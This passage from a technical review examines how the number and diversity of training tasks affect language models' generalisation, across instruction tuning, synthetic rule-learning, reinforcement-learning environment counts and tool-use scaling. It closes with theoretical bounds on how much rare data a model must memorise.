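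Instruction tuning on about 40 tasks made the two largest models better at new tasks but made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at them. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity. In regression, by contrast, limited capacity is thought to push a network towards generalising.

Smaller models can also benefit from training on many kinds of instruction. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors and set aside 119 English tasks for testing. They excluded any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, leaving 757 English tasks for training. After training on these, a T5 model with fewer than 3 billion weights scored 48.0 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. An untuned T5 model with 11 billion weights scored 30.2, barely more than the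 28.5 achieved by copying an example answer from the prompt.

The score on new tasks rose by about the same amount each time the number of training tasks doubled. Using more than 64 examples per task didn't help. The smaller T5 model trained on 757 tasks did about as well as a 3-billion-weight model trained on 128, so more tasks could make up for a smaller model.

This steady rise shows no threshold but does not rule one out, because the score is an average over 119 very different tasks. If each became solvable at a different number of training tasks, the average would rise smoothly.

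Chung and colleagues enlarged the collection again in 2022 and used it to train Flan-T5. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested how the number of tasks affected performance by fine-tuning T5 models of five sizes on random subsets of 8 to 1,836 tasks. Every subset included the same eight tasks, so they could measure performance on familiar tasks as well as new ones.

Performance on the eight familiar tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and declined less. Performance on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tasks, and only the smallest model peaked before 1,836 tasks. Regression networks also get worse at the tasks in their pool and better at new ones as the pool grows. In the language models, however, the decline may have occurred only because the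 eight tasks made up a smaller share of the training.

### Rewriting strings with a fixed amount of data

In most of these comparisons, adding tasks also brings more varied text and more kinds of answer. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) avoids this with an artificial task. The model receives a rule and a string, and must replace the first occurrence of one group of letters with another. With the rule "ab becomes xyz", for example, "ccabd" becomes "ccxyzd". The networks were small transformers with no pretraining, so they had no earlier exposure to such tasks.

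Every network trained on a million examples, but the number of rules those examples covered varied. Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never succeeded on new rules, although they saw more than 3,300 examples of each training rule. Networks trained on 1,000 or more rules always succeeded, with a sharp change at around 400. More data cannot explain the improvement, because the total stayed constant and the number of examples per rule fell as the number of rules grew.

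Variety among the rules mattered too. Zhang and colleagues trained some networks only on rules with a regular pattern, such as letters repeated several times in a row. These networks could apply new rules of the same kind, but their accuracy on less regular rules was always zero. Networks trained on three kinds of regular rule together could also apply less regular ones if there were more than 500 rules.

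In another test, the letters to be replaced occurred between 1 and 20 times in a string. With 500 rules, networks whose training strings all had the same number of occurrences reached at most 7% accuracy. Networks trained on a mixture of five different occurrence counts reached 62%.

Uneven data had an effect only near the threshold. When a few of 1,000 rules supplied most of the examples, accuracy on new rules dropped steeply, but with 10,000 or 100,000 rules it hardly changed. A rule that almost never appears adds little to the effective number of rules, so uneven data lowers that number, but this matters only if the number is already low.

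Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2, a pretrained language model with 7 billion weights, on a harder version in which it had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters. When trained on few instructions, the model succeeded only when the word was absent and it could return the sentence unchanged. With more instructions but still 40,000 training examples in total, it also learned to do the replacement. This is the closest link between the controlled experiments and real language models, though the task is still artificial.

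### Counting tasks in reinforcement learning

More recent studies train language models by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as puzzles and coding exercises. In these studies, K is usually the number of environments, not the number of problems.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 20,000 coding problems from one environment with training on 20,000 spread over four. Using four environments improved results on mathematics tests, which were outside the training domain. In *Forge* (2026), a model trained on ten optimisation tasks scored 53.6 on tests outside its training domain, compared with 53.0 for a model trained on three tasks with 3.3 times as much data per task. The paper concludes that diversity matters more than quantity, but a difference of 0.6 points is weak support, since changing only the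 training schedule made a difference of 0.2.

*RLVE* trained each of four language models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with each set containing the smaller ones, and all four models benefited from more environments. The set of one contained only multiplication, and the set of four added division, sorting and a number game. The study used a single sequence of sets, so part of the gain could come from which environments it added rather than how many.

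In *InternBootcamp*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew random sets of 8, 32, 128 and 512 tasks from a collection of 704 and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each. They repeated the 8-task case with four different sets and averaged the results. Training on more tasks improved the final score and made learning faster. In the experiments on scrambled images, by contrast, more tasks lengthened the plateau before learning began, but those networks started from random weights.

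*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), which trained models to carry out work through a computer's command line, found that many of its training environments were unnecessary. Reducing the training domains from eight to four did not lower the overall score on about 300 held-out tasks, and there was no significant loss in the excluded domains. A model trained only on debugging and system administration, about 800 environments in all, still improved at numerical and data tasks. The paper attributes this to general changes in how the model works. The model had also been through supervised training before this stage, so it may have needed only a little practice to use what it already knew.

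### Which count matters

The largest of these studies used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, because repeating the latter hundreds of times would have cost too much. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, had a language model write 64 imitation apps for shopping, music, finance and similar purposes, with 10,472 functions that an agent can call. The number of tasks is then

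apps × instructions per app × starting databases per instruction

About a thousand tasks could consist of 64 apps with 16 instructions each, or 8 apps with 128 each. The researchers trained 849 models of four sizes on different combinations of app and instruction counts, using successful solutions from a stronger model, and tested them on apps and functions from other benchmarks.

As the total grew, adding apps became more useful than adding instructions for the same apps, and reusing an instruction with a new database became more useful than writing a new one. The researchers fitted formulas without the largest runs, then used them to predict those runs' scores. A formula that included the composition of the data had an average error of 0.03 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the number of tasks.

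Each task supplied exactly one training example, so what Szot and colleagues call the number of tasks is also the number of training examples, n. The number of apps is closer to K. Counting separate instructions, the most obvious approach, can therefore be a poor choice.

Longpre and colleagues had found the same problem in instruction tuning. They trained the same 3-billion-weight T5 model on several older collections. It scored 35.6 on MMLU after training on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has about 1,600 tasks by their count, and 41.4 after training on the 62 tasks from Wei and colleagues. They warn that each collection defines a task differently and that adding more tasks from one source may eventually stop helping.

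Another of their tests comes closer to adding tasks without adding datasets. They inverted existing tasks, for instance by giving the model an answer and asking for the question. Leaving out these inverted tasks lowered the MMLU score from 50.3 to 41.7 but left the score on familiar tasks at 73.8. The inverted examples are still extra training material, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of K, but reversing data that was already available improved the model's performance on new tasks a lot.

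### New to the training, but not to the model

A larger random set of tasks is more likely to include something close to the test. *RLVE* chose its 50 test environments at random from 400. They include a version of the Countdown number game, a skyscraper logic puzzle, and the problem of finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. The training set of 256 environments includes a close variant of each of these three, while the set of 16 includes none. The improvement from 16 to 256 could therefore come partly from practice on near copies.

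The overlap may be greater in Li and colleagues' experiments. They removed training problems identical to test problems but allowed the same categories of task in both. Faulty tasks also inflate their count, since a language model wrote most of the environments. In a manual check of environments that had passed an automatic test, 19% had errors in meaning and 11% were too simple, though the researchers filtered the collection further before training.

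Holding out whole types of task, as Wei and colleagues did, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because pretraining data already includes many tasks. Reinforcement learning may only make existing abilities more reliable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on mathematics raised a model's success rate on an unrelated reasoning task from 3.8% to 9.9%. Before this training, the model solved 34% of the problems at least once when given 1,024 attempts. That share rose to 51% after training, so existing ability may not explain the whole gain. Another model's success rate on single attempts fell after the same kind of training, so the effect of training on a new task depends on the model.

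The content of a training environment can matter more than how similar it looks to the test. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that models kept more of their ability in other environments when they trained in ones that required them to read a lot of information and make long plans. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, prepared models well even for realistic environments.

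Varying the number of examples per task at several task counts, as in the experiment that located the regression threshold, would help with some of these confounds. Wang and colleagues suspected that too many examples might lead to overfitting, but they observed a levelling off. In *RoboTalk* (2026), more demonstrations steadily improved robots' performance on the training tasks but had an unpredictable effect on held-out ones. Neither result shows a reversal like the one in regression.

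### Rare cases that have to be stored

A language model sometimes has to memorise rare material. For example, it may see only one or two texts about a small village during training, and it can't work out the village's history by generalising from other texts if the prompt doesn't contain it.

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, prove how much storage such cases require in a simple setting. Each cluster has a random centre in d dimensions, and its examples are noisy versions of that centre. The learner sees m examples from a cluster and must then distinguish new members from random points. The paper counts only excess memorisation, the information the trained model contains about its particular examples beyond what it has learned about the cluster.

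Let c be the correlation between each coordinate of an example and the same coordinate of the centre. Two examples from one cluster then have a correlation of only c² in each coordinate. If d is 10,000 and c is 0.2, this is 0.04, far too weak to see in any single coordinate. A learner can still recognise a new member by multiplying it with a stored example, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results. The sum is about 400 for a member and about 0 for a random point, with a typical variation of 100 in both cases. A cut-off at half the expected sum for a member gives these errors:

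| Examples seen | Coordinates stored | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 26% |
| 10, averaged | 1,000 | 4% |

With one example, the learner has to keep most of the coordinates, including their noise, because it cannot identify which ones reflect the centre. Averaging ten examples removes much of the noise, so keeping a tenth of the coordinates is nearly enough.

Feldman and colleagues show that no cleverer method avoids this. A new example has so little in common with the training examples that only a small part of anything stored about them can help to recognise it. For every bit of information that the model needs about a new example, its excess memorisation is at least

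(1 − c²) / (c⁴ · m) bits

which is 600 bits for one training example and 60 for ten. When c is just large enough for one example to be sufficient, the requirement grows in proportion to d/m. It applies to every learning algorithm, so a different architecture or training method cannot get around it without losing accuracy.

For a mixture of K clusters, the storage requirements of the clusters add up, and clusters with fewer examples contribute more. Earlier work by Brown and colleagues (2021) covered only clusters seen exactly once. With 1,000 equally common clusters and 1,000 training examples, about 370 clusters appear exactly once. With 6,900 examples, only about seven do, so the earlier result establishes only a very small storage requirement. Under the new result, a typical cluster, with seven examples, still requires about a seventh as much storage as a cluster seen once, and nearly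 all 1,000 clusters contribute.

More clusters therefore mean more to store, whereas in regression a larger pool of tasks leads networks to stop storing them. This is because a regression network can apply a general method to the examples of the new task in its context, while in the cluster problem the examples appear only in training. Comparing a new point with stored examples is also a general method, but the model has to memorise the examples to use it. A model can thus generalise and memorise at once, much as the transformers trained on classes of uneven frequency did, although those stored the common classes and read the rare ones from the context.

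Feldman and colleagues connect this to language models by noting that models represent similar texts as nearby points, and that natural data contains many small clusters of such points. They cite an estimate by Nasr and colleagues that at least 0.85% of the training data of a 2023 version of ChatGPT could be extracted from it. The connection is an analogy, and the storage required depends strongly on the kind of cluster. In another of their examples, some coordinates are identical in all members of a cluster and the rest are random. A few examples are then enough to show which coordinates are noise, and the storage required falls roughly as d/4^m, so each further example cuts it to a quarter. Nobody has measured which of these rates, if either, applies to text.
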